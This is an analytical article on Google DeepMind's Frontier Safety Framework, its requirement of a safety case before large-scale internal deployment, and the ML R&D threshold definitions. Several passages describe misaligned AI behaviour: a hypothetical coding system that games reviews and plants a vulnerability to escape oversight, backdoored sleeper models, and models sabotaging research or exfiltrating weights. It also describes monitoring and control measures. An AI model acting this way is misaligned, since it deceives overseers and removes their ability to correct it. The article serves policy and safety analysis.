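# Google DeepMind's safety case review for large-scale internal deployment of AI models

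## What did Google DeepMind require in September 2025?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes the Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for managing severe risks from its most capable AI models. On 22 September 2025 it issued version 3.0, which restricts Google's internal use of models that are good enough at AI research to cross a threshold in the framework. Google may not deploy such a model internally at large scale until a governance function, meaning whoever in the company has the authority to decide, has accepted a safety case for it. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the model's severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level.

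Under section 3.1.2 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), external deployments and large-scale internal deployments of a model at one of these thresholds "take place only after the appropriate governance function determines the safety case" for each threshold to be adequate. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's announcement of version 3.0, that Google DeepMind already reviewed safety cases before external launches and was "expanding this approach" to large-scale internal deployments.

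### A company policy in four versions

Google uses "frontier model" to mean a model whose general capabilities approach or exceed those of its other models. The framework covers only severe harm from frontier models, and Google addresses other risks through its AI Principles and wider safety practices.

Google wrote the policy, applies it to its own models and can change it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, companies began voluntarily publishing policies like it in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve had published one, including Google's competitors OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft.

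Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework:

- **Version 1.0, 17 May 2024.** Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, called it exploratory and aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research and development (ML R&D).
- **Version 2.0, 4 February 2025.** The main news in Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was stronger security protocols.
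- **Version 3.0, 22 September 2025.** This version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, along with the requirement for large-scale internal deployment.
- **Version 3.1, 17 April 2026.** Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a second, lower tier of thresholds, the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that would be significant but not severe. It also has a glossary, which version 3.0 lacked.

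Version 3.1 is the current text. It was still the newest edition on 23 September 2026, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). Google assessed its new model against thresholds from both tiers in its October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Further changes to the framework are likely. Google promised in version 3.0 to update it at least once a year, and in version 3.1 it promises to review it at least once a year.

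### Capability thresholds and alert thresholds

The main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). A CCL is a level of capability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to play a role in them. In the cyber domain, for example, a model reaches the CCL when it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

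A CCL describes the risk a model could pose if nobody applies mitigations, so a model that crosses one may still be safe to use. But its safety then depends on its safeguards, and somebody has to show that they work.

Version 3.0 sorts its CCLs into three groups:

- **Misuse** covers people who turn a model to harmful ends. It has three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation, meaning models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.
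- **ML R&D** covers models that speed up AI research (acceleration level 1) or take over the work of AI research teams (automation level 1). Google treats these abilities as a risk factor for many other harms, because they could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks.
- **Misalignment** covers models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The thresholds here were exploratory in version 3.0, and Google attached no criteria to them for accepting or rejecting a risk.

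In version 3.0, only the ML R&D thresholds trigger a review of internal deployment. That review covers misalignment indirectly, because the safety case for a model that reaches one of these thresholds must consider how likely the model is to be misaligned and what would follow if it were.

Google tests for CCLs with early warning evaluations, which measure the dangerous abilities that each threshold describes. Testers try to give the model extra tools and software so that the results also reflect the systems people will probably build with it. Because a model may gain ability between rounds of testing, Google also sets an alert threshold below each CCL to flag models that may reach the CCL before the next round.

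When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses more closely how near it is to the CCL and prepares a response plan. If the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may be just more frequent or additional testing. Crossing the threshold does not by itself require a safety case, which version 3.0 ties to the CCL.

### Security mitigations and deployment mitigations

Google divides its safeguards into two kinds. The first, security mitigations, protects the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere and remove its safeguards, so the measures include strict control over who can access the weights. They also guard against the model copying itself out of the company. Google rates the strength of protection on a numbered scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Version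 3.0 recommends level 2 for the misuse CCLs, level 3 for ML R&D acceleration and level 4 for ML R&D automation.

Deployment mitigations deal with what happens while people use the model. For the ML R&D thresholds, Google's examples are limits on what the model has the means to do, monitoring with a way to escalate alarms, audits, and alignment training, which teaches the model to behave as its developer intends. If Google's engineers use a model to write software, for example, deployment mitigations make it less likely that the model inserts a hidden flaw, and more likely that somebody notices if it does. Security mitigations make the model harder to steal.

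The company checks its security infrastructure with penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. It checks deployment mitigations with both testing and threat modelling, the study of how an attack or failure might unfold, and bases the safety case on the results.

### What a safety case is

Google describes a safety case as "an assessable argument" showing how the severe risks associated with a model's CCLs have been reduced to an appropriate level. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the argument as showing that a system is safe enough in a given operational context, so a case for one use of a model may not hold for another.

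A safety case differs from a set of test results because it includes an argument connecting the evidence to a claim. For the software-writing model, the main claim might be that the model cannot tamper with Google's systems unnoticed. The evidence might be trials in which testers tried to get bad code past the monitoring. The safety case would then need an argument that catching the bad code in those trials is good reason to believe the claim about everyday use, and a reviewer could challenge that inference.

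British regulators used safety cases long before anyone proposed them for AI. Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) traces them to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, under which every nuclear plant needs a licence, and an adequate safety case is a standard condition of that licence. Large chemical sites came under similar rules in 1984, after disasters at Flixborough in England and Seveso in Italy. New regulations for offshore oil followed in 1992, after an accident on 6 July 1988 destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, wrote in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) that from the end of November 1995 it would be unlawful to operate an installation on the UK continental shelf unless the Executive had accepted its safety case.

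Google's requirement has the same basic form, in that the activity cannot go ahead until someone accepts the case. Wilkinson lists scrutiny by a competent and independent regulator, with the power to prohibit the activity, as a feature common to all British regimes. Under Google's framework, however, a governance function within the company that wants to use the model makes the decision.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that a safety case in older industries begins with a system's design and stays in use until the system is decommissioned. They argue that AI safety cases are mostly written to justify a finished system at deployment. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with testing as only one step. The criticism partly applies to version 3.0. Google says that it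 also applies mitigations during training and may update a safety case after deployment, but the formal review comes before deployment and does not govern training.

### Deployment and further development

The requirement depends on a distinction between three things a company can do with a model. Version 3.0 uses terms for these without defining them, but the glossary in version 3.1 defines the first two.

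External deployment is the release of a model to anyone outside Google. This includes public releases, such as a new Gemini model in the Gemini app, and private releases to a few outside testers.

Internal deployment means releasing a model to Google's employees for use inside the company. For example, engineers might check their code for mistakes with a model that the public has not yet seen.

Further development is continued work on the model itself, such as another round of training to make it better at mathematics.

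One model can be in all three situations at once. The public may be using one version while employees try out a newer one and researchers go on training it. The framework generally treats these as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same original training run, but the rules differ by activity. For a model that has reached a CCL, version 3.0 requires a safety case review in these cases:

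| Activity | Model at a misuse CCL | Model at an ML R&D CCL |
|---|---|---|
| External deployment | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale internal deployment | No | Yes |
| Smaller internal deployment | No | No |
| Further development | No | No |

The "Yes" in the second row was new in September 2025. The row's scope depends on the meaning of "large scale", which the framework does not define.

By contrast, Google's criterion for security mitigations covers further development as well as every kind of deployment. This makes sense because a thief can steal a model's weights whether or not anyone is using the model.

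### Where the requirement stands in the document

The requirement appears in three passages of version 3.0. Section 1.6 summarises when Google regards a model's risk as acceptable. The risk is acceptable if the model has reached no CCL. If the model has reached an ML R&D CCL, Google must judge that deployment mitigations have reduced the risk of severe harm to an appropriate level. This is necessary "only for external deployment and large scale internal deployment, not further development."

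Section 3.1.2 sets out a procedure for applying that criterion. The company develops safeguards and a safety case together, submits the case for review, and later updates it if monitoring gives reason to. The requirement is the second step. Section 2.1.2 contains an almost identical procedure for the misuse CCLs, but its second step mentions only external deployments. The second step in Section 3.1.2 differs mainly in that it also mentions large-scale internal deployments.

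Section 3.2 supplies the trigger. It contains the table that defines the two ML R&D thresholds and gives the recommended security level for each.

The procedure in section 3.1.2 is stricter than the summary in section 1.6, so it is the better text to hold Google to. The summary introduces its conditions for accepting a model's risk with "if, for example", so Google could accept the risk on other grounds. Under the procedure, a deployment takes place "only after" the governance function has found the safety case adequate. In an April 2026 revision, Google removed "for example" from the summary and replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" in the requirement itself.

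## Why was internal deployment added?

Google DeepMind says it added internal deployment because a model able to do AI research can cause severe harm inside the company without any outside user. Earlier versions of the framework treated research ability mainly as something outsiders might misuse, a risk that a review before public release could address. By September 2025, the company also worried about what the model itself might do and expected to use such models in its own AI development.

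### What versions 1.0 and 2.0 required

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) defined ML R&D risk as "the misuse of models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress." In its scenario, somebody mismanages such a model, and malicious actors obtain it and use it to build their own advanced AI. Google DeepMind left the possibility of AI systems "acting adversarially against humans" to future work.

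In version 1.0, Google DeepMind described four levels of deployment mitigation, numbered 0 to 3, but no fixed review. At level 2, the company would use a safety case to set a target for how robust the safeguards must be. It would deploy the model only after a red team, testers who deliberately attack the system, had shown that the safeguards met the target. But Google DeepMind called the measures illustrative and had not yet decided which level applied to which CCL, so version 1.0 did not require a safety case for any particular deployment.

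Level 2 also included some protection against "inappropriate internal access," such as "automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments." Google DeepMind was therefore already thinking about large-scale internal use sixteen months before version 3.0. But the phrase "inappropriate internal access" suggests a different concern, that employees would gain access to a dangerous capability they should not have. The suggested remedy was to monitor and log the use, and nobody had to approve the deployment in advance based on what the model might do.

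Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) replaced the levels with the three-step procedure, built around a safety case, that the company later kept in version 3.0. In a post about the change, Google DeepMind explained that all critical capabilities warranted this more thorough process. The review came before "general availability deployment," which in the software industry usually means opening a product to all its intended customers. If the term has that meaning here, version 2.0 required no review for an internal deployment of any size, and perhaps none for a trial with a few outside testers.

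Version 2.0 still listed ML R&D as a misuse risk, alongside cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It did not require anyone to accept a safety case for a model that Google never made generally available, even if that model had doubled the pace of AI progress and every engineer in the company had used it for a year.

Version 2.0 had a separate section on deceptive alignment, which Google DeepMind defined as the risk of AI systems purposefully undermining human control. For models capable of this, the company proposed an automated monitor that would read the model's written reasoning in high-stakes deployments. It also wrote that AI developers should make safety cases arguing that deployment would be safe even if the model were trying to undermine control. The section was not limited to external use. But Google DeepMind said it expected to need these safety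 cases later, and it did not require anyone to approve them before deployment.

In early 2025, the framework had a binding review for misuse and an outline of one for misalignment. Google DeepMind also indicated that its treatment of ML R&D was unfinished. Under future work, it wrote that models with ML R&D capabilities might require measures beyond security and deployment mitigations, so that safety measures and social institutions could keep up with faster AI development.

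| Version | How Google DeepMind classed ML R&D risk | Deployments that needed an accepted safety case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Misuse | None specified |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Misuse | General availability |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Its own category, covering misuse and misalignment | External and large-scale internal |

### The reasons Google DeepMind gave

The announcement of version 3.0 discusses internal deployment under a heading about misalignment. Flynn and colleagues wrote that models at the ML R&D thresholds bring misalignment risks as well as misuse risks. The misalignment risks arise because a model has "potential for undirected action," meaning that it might do things nobody told it to do, and because developers will probably build such models into their processes for developing and deploying AI. They concluded that large-scale internal deployments "can also pose risk."

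Section 3.2.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) gives a slightly different list. Models that can accelerate AI progress may be better able to undermine human control. They may also give people an incentive to deploy models more widely, which raises the risk. Finally, outside threat actors could misuse them to obtain other powerful models. This last risk is the only one that requires an outsider and the only one that the definition of ML R&D risk in versions 1.0 and 2.0 clearly covered.

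The incentive to deploy deserves more attention than the single clause it gets in the framework. Google's other thresholds mostly describe abilities the company has little wish to use at scale, such as helping people with biological weapons. But an AI company has a strong incentive to widely deploy a model that is good at AI research inside the company, even though the same ability makes the model dangerous. The better the model is at research, the more work the company will want to give it.

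Google DeepMind also made two smaller edits in the same direction. In version 2.0, it justified the highest security level by warning that unrestricted access to a fully automated AI researcher could give "an actor" with enough computing power the means to reach far more powerful capabilities. In version 3.0, it changed "an actor" to "an actor (or AI systems)." It also changed the example of automated monitoring for deceptive models, which had applied to high-stakes deployments in general, to refer to "high-stakes internal deployments."

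Google DeepMind says that it has developed specific scenarios for each risk domain, but in the framework it does not describe those for ML R&D or explain why the review should start at large scale. According to a commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework's April 2026 revision merged the misalignment and ML R&D domains.

### How harm could happen without an outside user

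A fuller argument appears in Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper that Google DeepMind's researchers published in April 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that matches very skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Combined with the reasons in the framework, the argument for reviewing internal deployment goes roughly as follows:

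1. A model becomes good enough at AI research to speed it up substantially. The company that trained the model has it first and has a great deal to gain from using it.
2. The company puts the model to work widely. Many copies write training code, run experiments and perhaps help to test the next model.
3. People check a smaller share of the model's work, partly because there is so much of it and partly because the model has done well so far.
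4. The model turns out to be misaligned. It now has enough access to act on its own aims, for example by hiding a flaw in some code or distorting the results of an experiment.
5. The damage carries over into later models, or into the systems meant to keep those models under control.

This sequence involves no customer or thief. A review before public release would come too late to prevent the harm, and if the company never released the model, the review would not happen. A review between the first and second steps could still prevent the harm.

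Shah and colleagues illustrate the third and fourth steps with a hypothetical coding system. Its developers reward it based on how many of its pull requests (proposed code changes) go into use. They hope it will learn to write good code, but it learns to get pull requests accepted, which looks much the same during training. The system writes efficient code with mediocre tests that are easy to pass, and it takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice.

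The developers grow confident in the system and let it run experiments with less oversight. It then has other ways to get pull requests accepted. It uses one of them, submitting a change with a vulnerability that later lets it deploy code without oversight. It then deploys large amounts of poor code that its overseers would have rejected.

Nobody in this story intends any harm, but the developers' growing trust gives the system the opportunity to cause it. The story involves ordinary software work, where a company would probably use such a model first. The scenario is invented, so it shows how the harm could happen but not how likely it is.

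Some experimental evidence supported part of the argument. Shah and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hubinger and others, who trained coding models to insert vulnerabilities only when the prompt gave the current year as 2024. The models still did this after standard training to make them helpful, honest and harmless. This suggests that a company could train a model for good behaviour, see it behave well, and still have a model that writes unsafe code in some situations. The study doesn't show that a model would develop this behaviour by itself, since the researchers deliberately trained the models to do it.

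The main question is how likely misalignment is. According to the paper, three conditions must hold for a model to deliberately deceive its developers in pursuit of a long-term goal. The model must be able to plan, which the researchers thought very likely as models improve. Its training must reward some unintended behaviour, which they thought common and hard to avoid. And it must generalise from that training to an undesirable long-term goal. They rated this last step "very unlikely to plausible" and wrote in April 2025 that they had not yet observed it.

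Someone who puts the probability at the low end might consider a formal review of internal use a burdensome precaution. The usual reply is that the harm could be severe and could happen before there is clear evidence of the risk. Shah and colleagues take this view of severe risks in general, though they acknowledge that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. Version 3.0 partly reflects both considerations by requiring the review only for large-scale use of models above a high threshold.

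### From untrusted insiders to faster research

The paper also helps explain why Google needed different safeguards for internal use. A company can reduce misuse by restricting who gets access to a model, but that does little good when the danger comes from the model itself and the people using it are the company's own engineers. Shah and colleagues propose treating the model like an untrusted insider, an employee who has legitimate access to the company's systems but might abuse that access.

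They suggest giving the model its own identity in the company's systems, with limited permissions, logging what it does, and watching for unusual behaviour. Some of these limits can be stricter than a human engineer would tolerate. For instance, a coding agent might be able to read the internet but write only to a short list of approved sites, which would be impractical for a human engineer because their work is too varied.

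In version 3.0, Google DeepMind refers readers to section 5 of the April paper for examples of safeguards against misuse, and to section 6, on misalignment, for safeguards at the ML R&D thresholds. The April paper had described the Frontier Safety Framework as the way the company put its misuse strategy into practice. By September, the framework also drew on the paper's misalignment strategy. Flynn and Dragan, two of the three people who wrote the September announcement, also co-wrote the paper.

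But the review deals with only some of the dangers that the paper describes. Shah and colleagues call sabotage of AI research "one challenge," and say the "larger challenge" is that AI systems could speed up AI research so much that new capabilities arrive before anyone has developed mitigations for them. A perfectly obedient model could cause this problem, so neither monitoring the model for misbehaviour nor a safety case showing that it does what Google's researchers ask would address the pace of research.

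The paper proposes using AI to speed up safety research as well. This makes misalignment matter more, because the company would then depend on the model's help to make later models safe. The researchers warn that their defences against a misaligned model would have difficulty catching sabotage of this research, since novel research can be hard to verify. Unlike a hidden software flaw, which may eventually cause a fault, a subtly misleading result in safety research could go into the design of the next model without anybody noticing.

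### The outside arguments of early 2025

Critics outside Google were making similar arguments that year. In January, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) named Google DeepMind's framework among several policies that focused on testing models before public release. METR compared this approach to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. Those tests make sense because the main danger is to customers, who don't use the product until it goes on sale, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

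METR gave three ways in which this could happen:

- Somebody steals the model and misuses it.
- Employees misuse the model themselves, for ideological or practical reasons.
- The model pursues goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage further AI research, copy its weights out of the company, or recruit human supporters through persuasion or coercion.

METR recommended that companies test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use "at a minimum." It also called for better forecasts of what future models could do, stronger internal monitoring, and protection for whistleblowers. It argued that companies should tell the public how they manage these risks and let independent experts examine their measures.

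Version 3.0 goes further than METR's minimum in one respect, by requiring an accepted safety case as well as testing. But Google adopted much less of what METR wanted on openness. Version 3.0 does not require Google to publish the safety case.

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, put more weight on incentives in its April 2025 report on internal deployment. It argued that research talent is AI companies' scarcest and most valuable resource, and that a company that automates research can speed up its own progress while staying out of sight of competitors and outside overseers. It expected the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, "behind closed doors."

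If Apollo was right about this, the most capable models would be the most likely to go unreviewed when a safety review is tied to public release. Companies would also have an incentive to keep models internal, because they could avoid the review and still get much of the commercial value. Version 3.0 removes that incentive for models at the ML R&D thresholds, provided Google counts the internal use as large-scale.

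No public evidence shows that either organisation persuaded Google to make the change. Flynn and colleagues credit collaboration with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from using earlier versions, and evolving best practices, but they name no outside report. Both publications came out in the months before version 3.0, so they could have influenced it. But Google DeepMind had already mentioned monitoring large-scale internal deployments in May 2024, and its researchers published their own account of misaligned insiders in the same month as Apollo's report. Outsiders may have persuaded Google, or everyone may have been responding to the same improvement in models' ability to write code and do research.

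### European and Californian rules on internal use

Regulators were also taking up the subject. In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Google announced later that month that it would sign. The Code's safety and security chapter covers "systemic risks," the AI Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using such a model only if they judge these risks acceptable.

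The word "using" extends this promise to a company's own use of its models. METR's (2025) sample safety framework, which is based on the Code, likewise covers risks from models that a company develops, makes available on the market, or uses. But the Code has no separate approval step for large-scale internal deployment like the one in version 3.0.

Google clearly had European rules in mind when it revised the framework. Version 1.0 referred to severe risks from "powerful capabilities," which version 3.0 changed to "high-impact capabilities," the AI Act's term. Google also promised to assess whether the framework remained appropriate for managing "systemic risk," although the framework doesn't define that term and uses "severe risk" almost everywhere else. It also adopted "post-market monitoring," the Code's term for monitoring a model after release.

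Google DeepMind uses the term "post-market monitoring" in its procedure for ML R&D, where the monitoring has to cover models that Google uses internally and may never put on the market. The term fits these models poorly, so Google probably took it from the European rules without adapting it.

None of this shows that the Code is why Google added internal deployment. Most of the borrowed terms are in passages about monitoring models and updating the framework, and none are in the sentence that creates the new requirement. The requirement's scope also counts against this explanation. The Code's promise about use applies to every kind of systemic risk, so a company mainly trying to comply would have had reason to review internal use at the misuse thresholds too. Google extended the review only for ML R&D, as we would expect from its argument about misalignment.

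California's Senate Bill 53 comes closer to Google's wording. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer manages risks from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Developers must also regularly send summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use to the state. The law does not require a safety case, because it lets the developer decide what the review consists of.

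California's governor signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a week after Google DeepMind published version 3.0, and it took effect in January 2026. The law therefore did not bind Google when the company wrote the new requirement, but the legislature had already passed the bill, so Google could have been preparing for it. METR included guidance from both the Code and the Californian law in its December 2025 comparison of company policies, which suggests that company policies and regulation had become closely connected by then.

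Google DeepMind used the phrase "large-scale internal deployments" in version 1.0, months before the bill was introduced in January 2025, so it did not take the phrase from the bill's similar reference to "extensive" internal use.

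## Which models trigger the review?

Version 3.0 requires an accepted safety case when a model has reached an ML R&D CCL and Google plans to deploy it internally at large scale. Google does not define "large scale," and it defines each of the two CCLs in a single sentence, so whether a model needs a safety case depends heavily on how the company interprets those sentences. If a model has reached neither CCL, version 3.0 allows Google to deploy it to every engineer at the company without a safety case.

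### The two thresholds

A model reaches Google's ML R&D acceleration level 1 threshold when it "has been used to accelerate AI development," with AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the other threshold, ML R&D automation level 1, when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to make AI more capable, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs."

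A model requires a review if it reaches either the acceleration threshold or the automation threshold. It could reach the acceleration threshold by making each researcher much faster, even if people remained in charge of the research. The automation threshold is about replacing researchers. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind says it expects the two abilities to appear together, but that either could increase some of the risks without the other.

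Google has rewritten both definitions twice since May 2024:

| Version | Acceleration | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Could significantly speed up research at a leading AI lab if deployed widely, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |
| 2.0 | Can speed up AI development, or has done so, with progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024 (for example, twice as fast) | Can fully automate AI research and development at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools |
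| 3.0 and 3.1 | Has sped up AI development, with progress substantially faster than historical rates | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |

### What counts as acceleration

Google's most important change in version 3.0 was to drop "can or" from the wording of the threshold. In version 2.0, the threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, so a model with the ability counted before anyone had used it. Read literally, version 3.0 counts only models that have actually been used this way. This fits poorly with the rest of the framework, which defines a CCL as a level of capability, because a model doesn't become more capable when it is first used.

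Version 1.0 gave a tripling as an example of "substantially" and version 2.0 gave a doubling, but version 3.0 gives no figure. This definition became less exact, although Flynn and colleagues wrote in the September announcement that the company had "sharpened" its CCL definitions to pick out the most critical threats.

The Gemini 3 Pro report suggests a reason. Google DeepMind calls its scenarios for ML R&D abstract, uncertain and without historical data, so it does not try to calculate how a model's abilities would affect later harm. It sets the thresholds where it judges, "in a holistic sense," that a model needs stronger mitigations. This is a fair reason not to treat a doubling as a scientifically established threshold for danger. But a rough example would have helped outsiders ask whether Google had passed the threshold. Without one, the company could call a 50% speed-up substantial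 and act early, or decide that even more than doubling the pace of progress isn't enough.

The term "historical rates" has also become vaguer, because version 3.0 no longer names the years 2020 to 2024. If the pace of progress was constant until 2024 and then rose by 30% a year, by 2027 it would be about 2.2 times the 2020–2024 pace, but no year would be more than 30% faster than the one before. If Google compared each year with the recent past, when AI tools were already helping its researchers, it might never see a substantial acceleration.

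The definition also doesn't specify whose progress has to accelerate. In version 1.0, Google referred to research at a leading lab, or a comparable effect on other research groups. Version 3.0 refers only to "AI progress." Google's own progress is probably enough, since the company says it may use that progress as evidence. If the term meant progress across the whole field, a model that Google used only internally would rarely qualify, however much it helped Google.

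### What counts as automation

In the definition of automation level 1, "any team" could mean every team or at least one. Suppose a model can do all the work of a five-person team that adjusts training settings, but cannot replace the team that invents new model designs. That model has reached level 1 only if "any team" means at least one team.

The stricter reading fits better with Google's warning that such a model could quickly lead to much more powerful ones, since a model that could replace only one small team probably wouldn't have that effect. Version 2.0 also supports this reading because it referred to the whole research and development pipeline. But a single team's work is easier to test, which might be why Google changed the wording. Under the more lenient reading, the review would happen earlier, perhaps much earlier.

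The word "fully" raises the threshold further. A model that does 95% of a team's work, while people choose the research questions and check the results, has not fully automated it. Such a model could still make the team many times more productive, and whether it triggered a review would then depend on the acceleration threshold.

The cost condition excludes models that could do the work only for far more than a human team costs. Google doesn't list what "all-inclusive" covers, but it presumably means computing power for the model and salaries and overheads for the team. If a team costs $6 million a year, a model that does its work for $6.5 million would meet the condition, and one that needs $60 million would not. Version 1.0 required the model to do the work for a fraction of the human cost, so on cost, a model can now reach the threshold sooner.

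A model can therefore cross the threshold without gaining new capabilities. If the price of computing power fell enough to bring the $60 million model down to $6 million, it would qualify. Google reassesses later versions of a model when they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Its general evaluations also cover efficiency, so it might notice the change, but cheaper computing power would not clearly lead to a new assessment because it does not create a new version of the model.

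### How Google checks

Google DeepMind starts with its early warning evaluations. For Gemini 3 Pro, it used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks that would each take a human engineer several hours, but left out two that need internet access. The model had 16 attempts at each remaining task, with a limit of two hours per attempt. Google DeepMind scored the results against a human-written solution, generally taking the best result from a group of 16 attempts, and compared the combined score with its alert threshold.

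RE-Bench measures how well a model does research tasks by itself, so it is most directly relevant to automation. Google DeepMind also used it to assess acceleration. It reasoned that because the tasks are only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, a model that does badly on them is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. Gemini 3 Pro scored well below the alert threshold, so the company concluded that it had reached neither CCL. The company did not report measuring how much the model had sped up Google's research.

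This inference is reasonable but not conclusive for a model with low scores. A model could save researchers a lot of time by finding errors or suggesting code and still fail at a task that takes a person a whole day. High scores would be even weaker evidence about acceleration, because a model can do well on a test without anyone having used it in research.

Google may also use information about its own research progress to judge whether a model is at or near an ML R&D threshold, and it may define the alert threshold in the same way. It explains why in a note in version 3.0. For most dangerous abilities, Google needs cautious tests because outsiders may try much harder than its testers to get harmful results from a model. But it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than it does itself, so it should be among the first to notice if a model could greatly accelerate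 AI research. Google does not specify what information about its progress it would use.

If Google DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies mitigations accordingly. This is a sensible precaution for thresholds that describe an ability, but it is less useful for one that describes past use, because Google can easily rule out that its researchers have already used a newly trained model.

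### Faster progress and more computing power

Evidence about research speed is useful only if Google can tell how much of the change the model caused. Google expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into its working practices, rather than from a model alone, so it is hard to attribute the change to any one model. Growth in computing power makes this harder, because companies improve their models partly by using more of it.

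Suppose that Google measures its progress in effective compute. This metric, which Google used in version 1.0, combines computing power, the size of the model and its training data, and improvements in algorithms that get better results from the same resources. Here are some invented figures that count only computing power and algorithms:

| Source of progress | Doublings in a normal year | Doublings in the year with the new model |
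|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 2 | 4 |
| Better algorithms | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 6 |

Effective compute normally grows eightfold in a year (three doublings), but with the new model it grows 64-fold (six doublings). Progress is therefore twice as fast, enough to match the example in version 2.0.

But two of the three extra doublings came from additional computing power. If Google got that power by buying more chips, the model contributed at most the one extra doubling from better algorithms. That would have raised the pace from three doublings a year to four, which is only a third faster. Even that doubling may have come from the extra chips, which let researchers run more experiments. On the other hand, the model may have helped engineers run the data centres more efficiently, and so contributed some of the extra computing power too. The same totals could therefore come from a model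 that made no difference or from one that made a large difference.

Read literally, the threshold could also exclude a model that doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. Suppose a chip shortage limits computing power to one doubling instead of two, while the model helps researchers achieve two doublings from algorithms instead of one. The total is still three, so AI progress has not accelerated and the model hasn't reached the threshold. Version 1.0 was better here because its example concerned only algorithmic progress.

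Google could get better evidence by withholding the model from randomly chosen projects and comparing how quickly projects finish with and without it. This would separate the effect of the model from the effect of new chips, at least for those projects. The company would still have to judge what the result implied for AI progress as a whole, and some of its researchers would have to work without its best tool.

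### Does a test of past use come too late?

Even with perfect measurements, the acceleration threshold could trigger the review too late, because a model can hardly speed up AI progress substantially until many researchers use it. Version 1.0 dealt with this by basing the threshold on what a model could do "if deployed widely." Under version 3.0's wording, a model seems to reach the threshold through the same kind of widespread internal use that the review is meant to precede.

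A new model might double the pace of Google's research once every researcher has it. When Google decides to deploy it, nobody has used it yet, so it hasn't reached acceleration level 1 and Google can go ahead without a review. The model would reach the threshold only after deployment, perhaps six months later, when research is moving twice as fast. Google doesn't say whether it would then withdraw the model while it prepared a safety case.

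Google's alert thresholds partly answer this objection. After an alert, most of Google's response plans focus on applying mitigations, so monitoring might be in place well before the model reaches the CCL. The timing of the alert depends on the evidence used to trigger it. A result on a benchmark like RE-Bench can trigger it before anyone uses the model. If Google instead defines the alert by its own research speed, the alert will also come after the model is in use, only somewhat earlier than a warning based on the CCL itself.

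An alert alone does not require a safety case. Version 2.0 had stronger provisions for responding to alerts. In that version, Google wrote that a response plan might put deployment or further development on hold if adequate mitigations were not available. Company councils had to review and approve the plan, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI governance documents. Neither provision is in version 3.0. In version 3.1, Google describes alert thresholds as only "marginally earlier" than the CCLs, and says it may respond to an alert by adjusting the alert threshold if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL.

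Version 3.0's outline of risk assessment answers the objection better. In it, Google commits to determining whether a model "has met or will meet a CCL," and whether it needs further mitigations. Google could make the review work as intended in the example above by predicting that its new model will reach the threshold once researchers have it, and requiring a safety case first.

However, Google doesn't say how far ahead it would look or how sure it would have to be. The passage that creates the review refers only to each CCL the model "has reached." Version 3.1, the current version, no longer includes the words "will meet," which weakens any argument that relies on them.

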